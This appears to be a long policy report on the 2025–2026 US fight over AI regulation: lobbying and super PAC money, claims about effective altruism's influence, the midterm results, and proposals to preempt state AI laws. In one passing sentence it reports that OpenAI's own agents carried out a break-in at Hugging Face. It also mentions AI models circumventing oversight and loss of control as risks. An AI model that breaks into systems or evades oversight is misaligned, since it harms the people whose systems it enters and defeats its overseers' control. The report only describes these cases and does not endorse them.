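A memo then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. However, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report, later called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal suffering. The memo also raised abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. It named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the network's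 builders.

Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother has said he is not a member. These denials may reflect how they see themselves, but their personal ties to the movement are close. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. He said that for many years much more of the movement's money had gone to global health and development than to AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes went untold. The lack of a leader makes central control less likely, but one funder could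 still dominate the movement.

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggested that opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit fears about AI before they led to legislation. They also cited a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left, which made the movement an easy target for a Republican administration. The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public. In a Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

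### Looking for a plan

That autumn, several writers tried to show that the summer's warnings were part of a coordinated campaign. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made this charge against organisations that described themselves as independent. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, examined a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning about extinction. News reports had presented Coxon as a programmer who suddenly grew alarmed by his own work. Goertzel, who is also an AI researcher, wrote that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before joining any AI company and that the movement had helped him with publicity, but he thought Coxon's fear was sincere. If Goertzel is right, the press told a misleading story about Coxon, but that is not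 evidence about whether the warning was correct.

The most detailed version, Wang's (2026) *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. It claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. Wang began with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which, by Wang's count, 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter. Wang connected both to effective altruism through their funders, their leaders' past jobs and political donations, and an account on the movement's online forum.

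Some of these connections are real but weak. Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Wang added that Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed well before Hedley held that job. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler once worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is an unlikely employer for an opponent of AI.

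There is even less evidence of secrecy. Wang found Encode's funders on Encode's own website, and the nonprofits' help with the letter was also public. Nor could anyone have planned the Hugging Face break-in as part of a campaign, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out. Wang also noted that Lieu introduced his shutdown bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and that both Lieu and Representative Jay Obernolte had taken donations from Anthropic. That is fast for a bill, but members often have a draft ready when an event makes it newsworthy. Wang did document a small professional community whose members know one another and can organise a letter within a week, as trade associations routinely do.

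### Too close to the companies?

Other critics think effective altruists are too friendly to the AI industry. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a 2023 discussion on the movement's forum, one commenter cited a complaint by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had written that many of the movement's institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they might lose their influence inside AI companies. The commenter called this unhealthy but also accused Politico of bad faith.

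The complaint became more common as Anthropic grew rich. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

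This criticism is hard to reconcile with the one from the White House. A movement that won't push for a pause because it wants to keep its friends in the industry is unlikely to shut the industry down. Both criticisms could be partly right about different people, since some effective altruists build frontier models and others want to ban them. The groups on the critics' lists also disagree with each other. The Bull Moose Project counts the Center for AI Safety as part of the effective altruists' machine, but the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has argued on the same site as Williams that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with happy AIs.

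## Who pays for each side's message?

Technology companies spend far more than AI safety groups on lobbying Congress, but in the 2026 elections, super PACs that wanted stronger AI rules outspent those that opposed such rules. Lobbying money mostly pays people to talk to congressional offices, while super PACs buy advertisements, so one side's lobbying total is hard to compare with the other side's election total. The largest figures that critics quote also include charitable grants, many of which are unrelated to AI.

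### What the lobbying reports show

The table shows quarterly spending on federal lobbying, as the organisations reported it to Congress. The figures for ARI, and for Meta in 2025, are quarterly averages over a longer period. A dash means that no comparable figure was available.

| | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | $78,000 | $74,000 | Closed | Closed |
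| Encode | – | $50,000 | – | – |
| ARI | $350,000–400,000 | $350,000–400,000 | – | – |
| NetChoice | $110,000 | – | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| a16z | $650,000 | $790,000 | – | – |
| OpenAI | $560,000 | $620,000 | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $910,000 | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Meta | $6.6 million | $6.6 million | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |

Axios (2025) reported the 2025 figures for a16z, OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2026 figures come from two analyses by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics: *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

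In early 2025, OpenAI was spending about seven times as much on lobbying as the Center for AI Policy, and a16z about eight times as much. Meta was spending about 85 times as much, based on the full-year total of $26.29 million in Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. These ratios exaggerate the gap on frontier AI because Meta's total covers everything it lobbies on, including children's safety online, and a16z's covers cryptocurrency, while the Center for AI Policy's reports were almost entirely about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress.

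In 2026, NetChoice reported spending less on lobbying per quarter than the Center for AI Policy had a year earlier. But its lawsuits and most of its public comments to agencies don't count as lobbying, and members such as Meta and Google file their own reports.

ARI has the largest lobbying operation of the three safety groups in the table. Legis1 put ARI's spending at $2.81 million since April 2024 and listed $980,000 in fees to three outside firms. A group's own report should already include what it pays outside firms, so if the $2.81 million also includes amounts from the firms' reports, it counts some money twice and the averages in the table are too high.

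Encode spends much less. It reported $50,000 in a July 2025 filing with the U.S. Senate (2025), and Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists another $90,000 across three filings by an outside firm.

Anthropic is hard to place in either camp because it lobbies both for frontier safety rules that would cover it and for its commercial interests. It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on issues including AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is several times what ARI spends in a typical quarter, which makes Anthropic the best-funded lobbyist for frontier safety rules.

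### Who funds the safety groups?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) names its main supporters on its website, although the law does not require it to. The organisations are Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action, and the individuals are Brad and Julie Carson, Eric Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman. ARI does not list amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its work Coefficient Giving pays for.

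ARI also says that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. But its president, Carson, co-founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that has accepted $40 million from Anthropic. ARI's statement can still be true because the two organisations are separate, but a congressional aide who hears it should know about Carson's role in both.

Legis1 found two lobbying reports for Coefficient Giving's affiliate, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, in the second quarter of 2026. Both list $110,000, the same outside firm and the same four lobbyists, so they could represent $220,000 of lobbying or one payment reported twice. Neither report lists a subject, and the funder has many interests besides AI.

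### What is in the $5.9 billion?

The Bull Moose Project put the network's spending so far at $5.9 billion. About two-thirds of this, $3.9 billion, is Coefficient Giving's grants to all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. The Bull Moose Project does not say in its summary how much of the money went to AI.

Weiss-Blatt's earlier count is a better guide. It covers a partly different set of donors and puts funding for organisations concerned with existential risk at more than $1 billion. If that is roughly right, about a sixth of the $5.9 billion funded work on AI or other existential risks, and much of that money paid for technical research.

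The $611 million is political giving, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats. Most of it came from donors other than Moskovitz. Donations to a presidential campaign do not fund briefings for House offices on the risk of losing control of AI.

The New York Post made the $611 million figure sound more relevant to AI than it was. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the newspaper describing the money as donations to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. If a substantial share had gone to safety organisations, 99.8 percent could not have gone to Democrats.

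How much reached groups that try to influence Congress? The filings allow a rough estimate:

- ARI, Encode and the Center for AI Policy have reported about $3.5 million in lobbying between them.
- Lobbying was about a fifth of the Center's staff costs in early 2025. If the same ratio holds for all three, their total spending comes to about $17.5 million.
- RAND's grants of $15 million and the nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows bring the total to about $35 million.
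- Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action brings it to about $55 million, or slightly less than 1 percent of $5.9 billion.

This estimate leaves out several groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and later classes of Horizon fellows. The true share could be several times higher and still be small. The estimate also includes money that did not come from Open Philanthropy, the network's supposed central donor, which turned down the Center for AI Policy.

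Pixel Envy points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. Such ties don't make the project's figures wrong, or the warnings of safety groups that receive grants from Coefficient Giving.

### What does a shared donor prove?

Two groups that share a donor are more likely to have similar views, because donors choose groups they agree with. But sharing a donor does not show that the groups plan their message together. Better evidence of joint planning would be money moving between them, the same people running both, or a donor telling them what to ask for.

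The Center for AI Policy's closure suggests that the usual donors were not running a campaign to get strict rules through Congress, since they would probably have kept such a group open. It had registered lobbyists, a complete bill and regular meetings with the offices that handled AI. It kept lobbying at nearly the same rate until the end, spending $74,165 in its last full quarter, according to Legis1. In the group's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the staff told readers that it was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future", a few weeks after eight funders had declined or ignored its requests.

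ARI, which had Coefficient Giving's support and a milder message in 2025, survived, while the Center, which asked for permits and an emergency power to stop AI systems, closed. Another reading is that a few large funders can shape what Congress hears by choosing which groups to keep open, without coordinating anyone. The funders' reasons remain unclear, but critics have a stronger argument here when they object to concentrated funding than when they allege a secret plan.

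Some safety money meets the stricter test for coordination. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a campaign finance tracker, classes both Public First and the industry's Leading the Future as coordinated networks. Public First Action is connected to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026, the bipartisan super PAC raised about $3.4 million and passed $3.3 million to the Democratic one. This is coordination in the ordinary sense, and the super PACs disclosed it in their filings.

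### The industry's donors

Leading the Future is at least as tightly connected by the same test. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the money in AI politics, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Smaller contributors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

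All $25 million that the main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from a16z and its two founders. The PAC then sent $5 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms and $3 million to a committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

Donors are sometimes at odds with their own organisations. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by the company's staff. OpenAI had by then asked for mandatory federal rules, so treating Brockman's donations as the company's position would be misleading.

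Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, did not provide a list when Transformer asked for one for its article *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Leamer's earlier advocacy project belonged to a nonprofit that staff at the consulting firm Targeted Victory had set up. That nonprofit spent more than 75 percent of its 2022 and 2023 budget on the firm. Leamer is a former vice president of Targeted Victory, and Build American AI's president is a former managing director there.

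Leamer replied that Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist organisations had funded Transformer. This is true, and Transformer links to a list of its donors. That funding is relevant to readers, but it does not show who pays for Build American AI.

The industry side may not have more undisclosed money than the safety side. Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million when Anthropic had given $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). If the claim is right, donors the public cannot identify had given as much as $60 million. The group's figures at that point also conflict with Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic.

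### Paid influencers

Build American AI also paid people to repeat its message without telling their audiences who was behind it. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in spring 2026 that the marketing agency SM4 had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's AI. Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4 invited her to take part, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers.

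The sample script warned that China could get personal data from the speaker's children and take American jobs, and ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Two influencers who wrote for mothers and families posted videos in favor of American AI. Both labeled them as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. According to a briefing document, Build American AI next wanted left-leaning political commentators and men's lifestyle influencers.

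These excerpts appear in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, an opponent of the industry. The title overstates the evidence. Andreessen Horowitz gave to Leading the Future as a firm, but the other known donors are OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder, not the companies themselves.

The campaign matters to Congress because offices try to judge what voters think about AI, and a voter who has watched such a video may later call in good faith. It is the clearest case here of one side hiding who was speaking. Nobody has shown how many people it reached or whether it changed their minds.

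### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 21 July, which is why news reports from June put its gifts at $20 million and those from November put them at $40 million.

The restrictions on the money are less clear. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and that the group could not use them to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement, Anthropic (2026), mentioned no such limit. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported then that the company would spend the money on backing candidates, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) said much the same in its headline. The February text did not promise money to candidates,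 so the reporters may have inferred this from the group's links to super PACs. Anthropic's July statement is the only evidence that the restriction applied from the start.

Even a binding restriction would have a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for a group's issue advertising, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million directly to the bipartisan super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), and much of the rest of the money it raised that quarter came from other Anthropic executives and employees.

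### The 2026 elections

Estimates of total spending by AI super PACs differ slightly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker, reports $72.3 million as of 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger rules. Late filings probably explain some of the gap.

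Some of the $44.4 million came from Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which object mainly to the industry's political power rather than to the risk of catastrophe. Guardrails has support from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's count. The $15 million may include spending by allied groups, since Citation Needed counted $15.6 million in support from the network for all Democrats as of mid-2026. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation.

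In November, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races that Gage lists for it:

- Darline Graham, a Republican, lost the Senate race in South Carolina to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Press reports put the network's spending there at $4.8 million.
- Aaron Flint, a Republican, lost in Montana's 1st district.
- Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, lost in North Carolina's 1st district.

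Its candidates did win many safe seats, but such victories are weak evidence of what the money achieved. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives an example from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC network advertised winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The Democrats Public First backed did better than the Republicans. Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California all won. Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida all lost. Among the Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, and the cryptocurrency network had also spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

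A Democratic wave makes these results hard to interpret. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were likely to lose no matter who paid for their advertisements. The best evidence is that Public First's network got opposite results depending on the candidate's party. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were also all Republicans.

The same caution applies to Guardrails and Tomorrow Together, which won all 11 of their campaigns against candidates. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 wins were against only ten people, nine of them Republicans. The wave doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, but one race isn't enough to show that taking AI money loses a candidate votes.

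Much of voters' anger about AI was about data centers. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the poll can't show how many voters were thinking about frontier risk.

Super PACs can also influence members who never face their advertisements. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving because he feared Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence. Losing its competitive races makes the network less frightening, but it finished the election with just over $20 million and plans to continue through 2028.

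## How did the two sides argue over state AI laws?

Between May 2025 and the end of 2026, both sides wrote repeatedly to the same members of Congress about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Supporters of preemption tried several versions of it, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

| Date | Proposal | State laws affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the House budget bill | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | The Senate removed it on 1 July |
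| November 2025 | Addition to the annual defense bill | Reportedly a similarly broad group | The final bill left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None directly, but states faced lawsuits and lost grants | In force |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | A narrower bill followed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee |

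### The ten-year moratorium

In mid-May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to its part of the Republican budget bill. For a set period, states could not have enforced their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. They could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud.

NetChoice praised the plan the day after its release. On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025) announced that it, Encode, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance had led a letter opposing the plan.

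| | For the moratorium | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | A patchwork that would "crush U.S. innovators" and help China | Sexualized AI companions, social media algorithms and lost protection for whistleblowers |
| Evidence | More than 1,000 state bills that year | The groups' own work with families, and a comparison with social media |
| Request | Keep the moratorium, then pass a federal law based on a House task force's report | Take the moratorium out of the budget bill |
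| Signers | One trade association | 77 advocacy groups |

Both sides exaggerated. NetChoice counted bills, though most bills never become law. The advocates wrote that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control", although general laws on fraud, discrimination and injury would still have applied. ARI and Encode also signed a more careful letter, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Its signers argued that regulators often need AI-specific transparency rules before they can enforce a general law. For example, a state that has no right to find out how a hiring system works can't easily prove that the system discriminates.

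The House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May. Its *Documents for the Record* (2025) lists 16 submissions from the Republican side and 22 from the Democratic side. The submissions include a letter from dozens of startup founders and the letter from Encode and its partners, both addressed to the Speaker, the House minority leader, and the committee's chairman and senior Democrat. The founders called the moratorium "an opportunity for a reset" and hoped Congress would quickly write national standards afterwards. They accepted that AI may create new risks but did not name any.

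Business groups also wrote to their own states' delegations. The letters from Arizona and Colorado end with an identical sentence, so somebody probably circulated a template. Safety groups organised in a similar way. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an announcement of a letter from state legislators, lists Encode, ARI and Common Sense among the organisers. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. That November, a letter released by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) cited the opposition of 260 state lawmakers, apparently the signers of the earlier letter. The lawmakers' opposition was real, but it was not wholly separate from Encode's and ARI's.

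Senate rules require provisions in a budget bill to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. Encode AI (2025) argued that a state accepting any of this money could also lose its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme. By then the coalition had grown to more than 140 groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, publicised their letter on 28 June.

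Blackburn then agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses if they did not unduly burden AI. Opponents replied that a law written to control AI burdens it by design. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* credits the result to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

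Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to lose, and Republican leaders tried again within five months.

### How large was the patchwork?

NetChoice counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, while the startup founders counted more than 600 in the same month. The gap probably comes from different definitions of an AI bill. Neither figure measures how many rules a company would have to follow.

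The National Conference of State Legislatures, which opposed the moratorium (NCSL, 2025), later counted about 100 measures that 38 states had adopted that year, roughly a tenth of NetChoice's total. Many of these measures place few duties on private companies. A rule on how a state agency uses AI, for example, costs a startup nothing unless the startup sells to that agency. In a letter to the House committee, the Center for AI and Digital Policy cited the conference's finding that state AI legislation dealt mainly with consumer protection, deepfakes and the government's own use of AI.

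Very few state laws concern frontier models. When the House committee proposed the moratorium, no state had a law on these models' catastrophic risks, and California's governor had vetoed the best-known bill. By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois each had one. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the three laws' transparency rules as substantially identical. Illinois also requires audits, but a developer that complies with one of the laws has already done much of what the others require.

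The patchwork argument is much stronger for ordinary AI products. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, told the House committee that a startup pays $15,000 to $60,000 each time a state adds or changes a privacy law. It said an early startup has about $50,000 a month in resources, so one new law could use up more than a month's worth. These are Engine's own estimates for privacy laws, but a small company that sells hiring software could plausibly face similar costs from AI laws. That is a good reason for a common rule on hiring software, but not for blocking state laws on frontier AI that exempt such companies.

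### The defense bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025) reported on 19 November, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that Republicans were circulating preemption language again. House leaders wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. The same month, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

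Opponents in Congress answered with several letters. The one from Matsui's office cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The result does not show that the public wanted states to write those rules, so a supporter of one strict federal law could also cite it. On 3 December, the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross (2025) released a letter from House members about state laws that protect women and girls from harassment and abuse involving AI.

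After an attempt to override state AI laws through the defense bill failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The privacy group EPIC objected that a president can't cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law could override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission couldn't cancel state laws either.

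The administration still had some influence over states. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Colorado replaced its AI law with a lighter one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. But other states kept pursuing AI regulation, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, and Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

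### Two letters in early 2026

The executive order could not settle the matter, so both sides went back to Congress. On 28 January, in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), 43 organisations asked its members for temporary preemption. A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 29 other groups asked the Senate to reject broad preemption.

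| | 28 January, for preemption | 4 February, against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Higher prices, less competition and weaker national security | Deepfakes, workplace surveillance and harm to children and consumers |
| Evidence | Hundreds of state bills, with no estimate of their cost | The history of Section 230, with no figures |
| Request | Block "certain" state AI laws while Congress writes a national framework | Set a federal baseline and let states respond to new risks |
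| Signers | Free-market groups, 11 state think tanks and several trade associations, including NetChoice | Groups for parents, children and consumers, plus Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI |

No AI developer signed either letter, but the signers of the January letter included the accelerationist Alliance for the Future and Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the industry's super PAC network.

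In their main argument, the January letter's signers complained about a patchwork of inconsistent rules, but also that a few states could set "de facto national standards". The second problem would mostly remove the cost of the first, because a company that followed California's rules everywhere would have only one standard to meet. It would still be fair to complain that Californians would be making rules for people who can't vote in California.

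In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026), who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, argued against federal preemption of state AI laws. Knapp said that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were becoming a common national standard, so the feared 50-state patchwork did not exist. This argument is convincing for frontier models but less so for chatbots or hiring software, where state laws differ more.

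ARI's comparison with Section 230 was well timed, because the law, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, was about to turn 30 and senators in both parties were reconsidering it. But preemption of state AI laws is a different kind of protection, since someone injured by an AI product could still sue under ordinary state law unless Congress blocked that too. The January signers had said that existing laws would continue to apply, but not which state laws they wanted to block or for how long. A senator who supported California's frontier law therefore could not tell whether it would be blocked.

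### Where was loss of control?

None of these four documents mentions it, judging Encode's May letter by its published excerpts. The consumer advocates' letter of 19 May 2025 comes closer, mentioning attacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons at the end of a list that starts with rental prices.

The clearest exception came from whistleblower groups in a letter of 2 December 2025, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (Transparency International U.S., 2025). They named "loss of control" along with chemical and biological weapons and "power grabs". They also warned that a federal override could remove a protection in California's 2025 law, which covers employees who report a catastrophic risk even if their company has broken no law. Individual signers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,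 but neither ARI nor Encode signed.

In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and nearly 50 other groups urged Representative Lori Trahan to leave her talks with Representative Jay Obernolte on a deal to preempt state AI laws. They wrote about chatbots, deepfake pornography, social media and the billionaires behind the industry's super PAC. They did not mention loss of control over AI, although Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed the letter.

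The coalition against the moratorium hardly used warnings about loss of control, which made sense politically. It included teachers' unions, conservative family groups, musicians and AI safety groups. Many members probably had no view on frontier AI, but they only had to agree that states should keep their powers. The moratorium's defeat is therefore poor evidence that Congress had accepted the warnings.

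It also left the safety groups vulnerable if their allies accepted a separate deal. In June 2026, the White House offered to support children's online safety legislation, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, in exchange for preemption. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that free-speech groups objected. The offer addressed several complaints in the coalition's letters, but not the risk of a frontier model escaping its developer's control. If enough of the children's groups and artists had accepted it, safety groups could have lost both the state frontier laws and the coalition that had protected those laws.

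### The Great American AI Act

Trahan had opposed the 2025 moratorium, which Obernolte supported. According to Bullock, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan that a federal law was urgent. On 4 June 2026, she and Obernolte released a 269-page draft that combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

The draft addressed loss of control by requiring a large developer's public safety plan to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight while the company used it internally. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised this focus but opposed the draft's preemption of state AI laws. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson of ARI called the preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's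 home state.

The other reactions did not follow party lines. Two union presidents gave the draft a "hard no", and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice had praised the draft for creating a federal standard, but its policy director, Patrick Hedger, complained that "aggressive" audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

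Much of the dispute was about what "specifically regulating the development" of a model means. Trahan's office said the draft would replace the three state frontier laws, a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. Bullock thought courts would go further, for two reasons:

- The draft's definition of development includes setting training goals, fine-tuning a model and testing it before release.
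- Courts often look at what a law does instead of how a state labels it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court decided that California could not get around federal slaughterhouse rules by banning the sale of certain meat.

A state law that prohibited chatbots from having sexual conversations with children would seem to regulate the company that offers the chatbot. But if the company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development. Bullock thought some child-safety laws might be struck down for this reason, and that parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's new one almost certainly would be.

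Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". That was roughly true for children's safety, on which the draft offered little. It was wrong about frontier risk, because the draft would have created a licensing system for auditors, required incident reports and provided $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing center.

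### What would safety groups accept?

Bullock proposed a "one-to-one" exchange: Congress would override state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports only if it created strong federal rules on the same subjects. Bullock expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, and some child-safety advocates, to support such a bill or stay neutral. This is one lawyer's estimate, but it is consistent with Steinhauser's condition.

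The exchange could strengthen frontier rules. Illinois lets developers pay their own auditors and sets only vague standards for the work, which encourages lenient audits. A federal agency could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licenses. Bullock also feared what officials would do without a law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

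The whistleblower groups refused to accept preemption of state laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protections. Knapp wanted Congress to pass a safety framework first and leave the argument over state powers for later. Bullock worried more about losing future state laws than existing ones. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass laws on frontier AI, and a broad federal override could stop them from responding as models became more dangerous.

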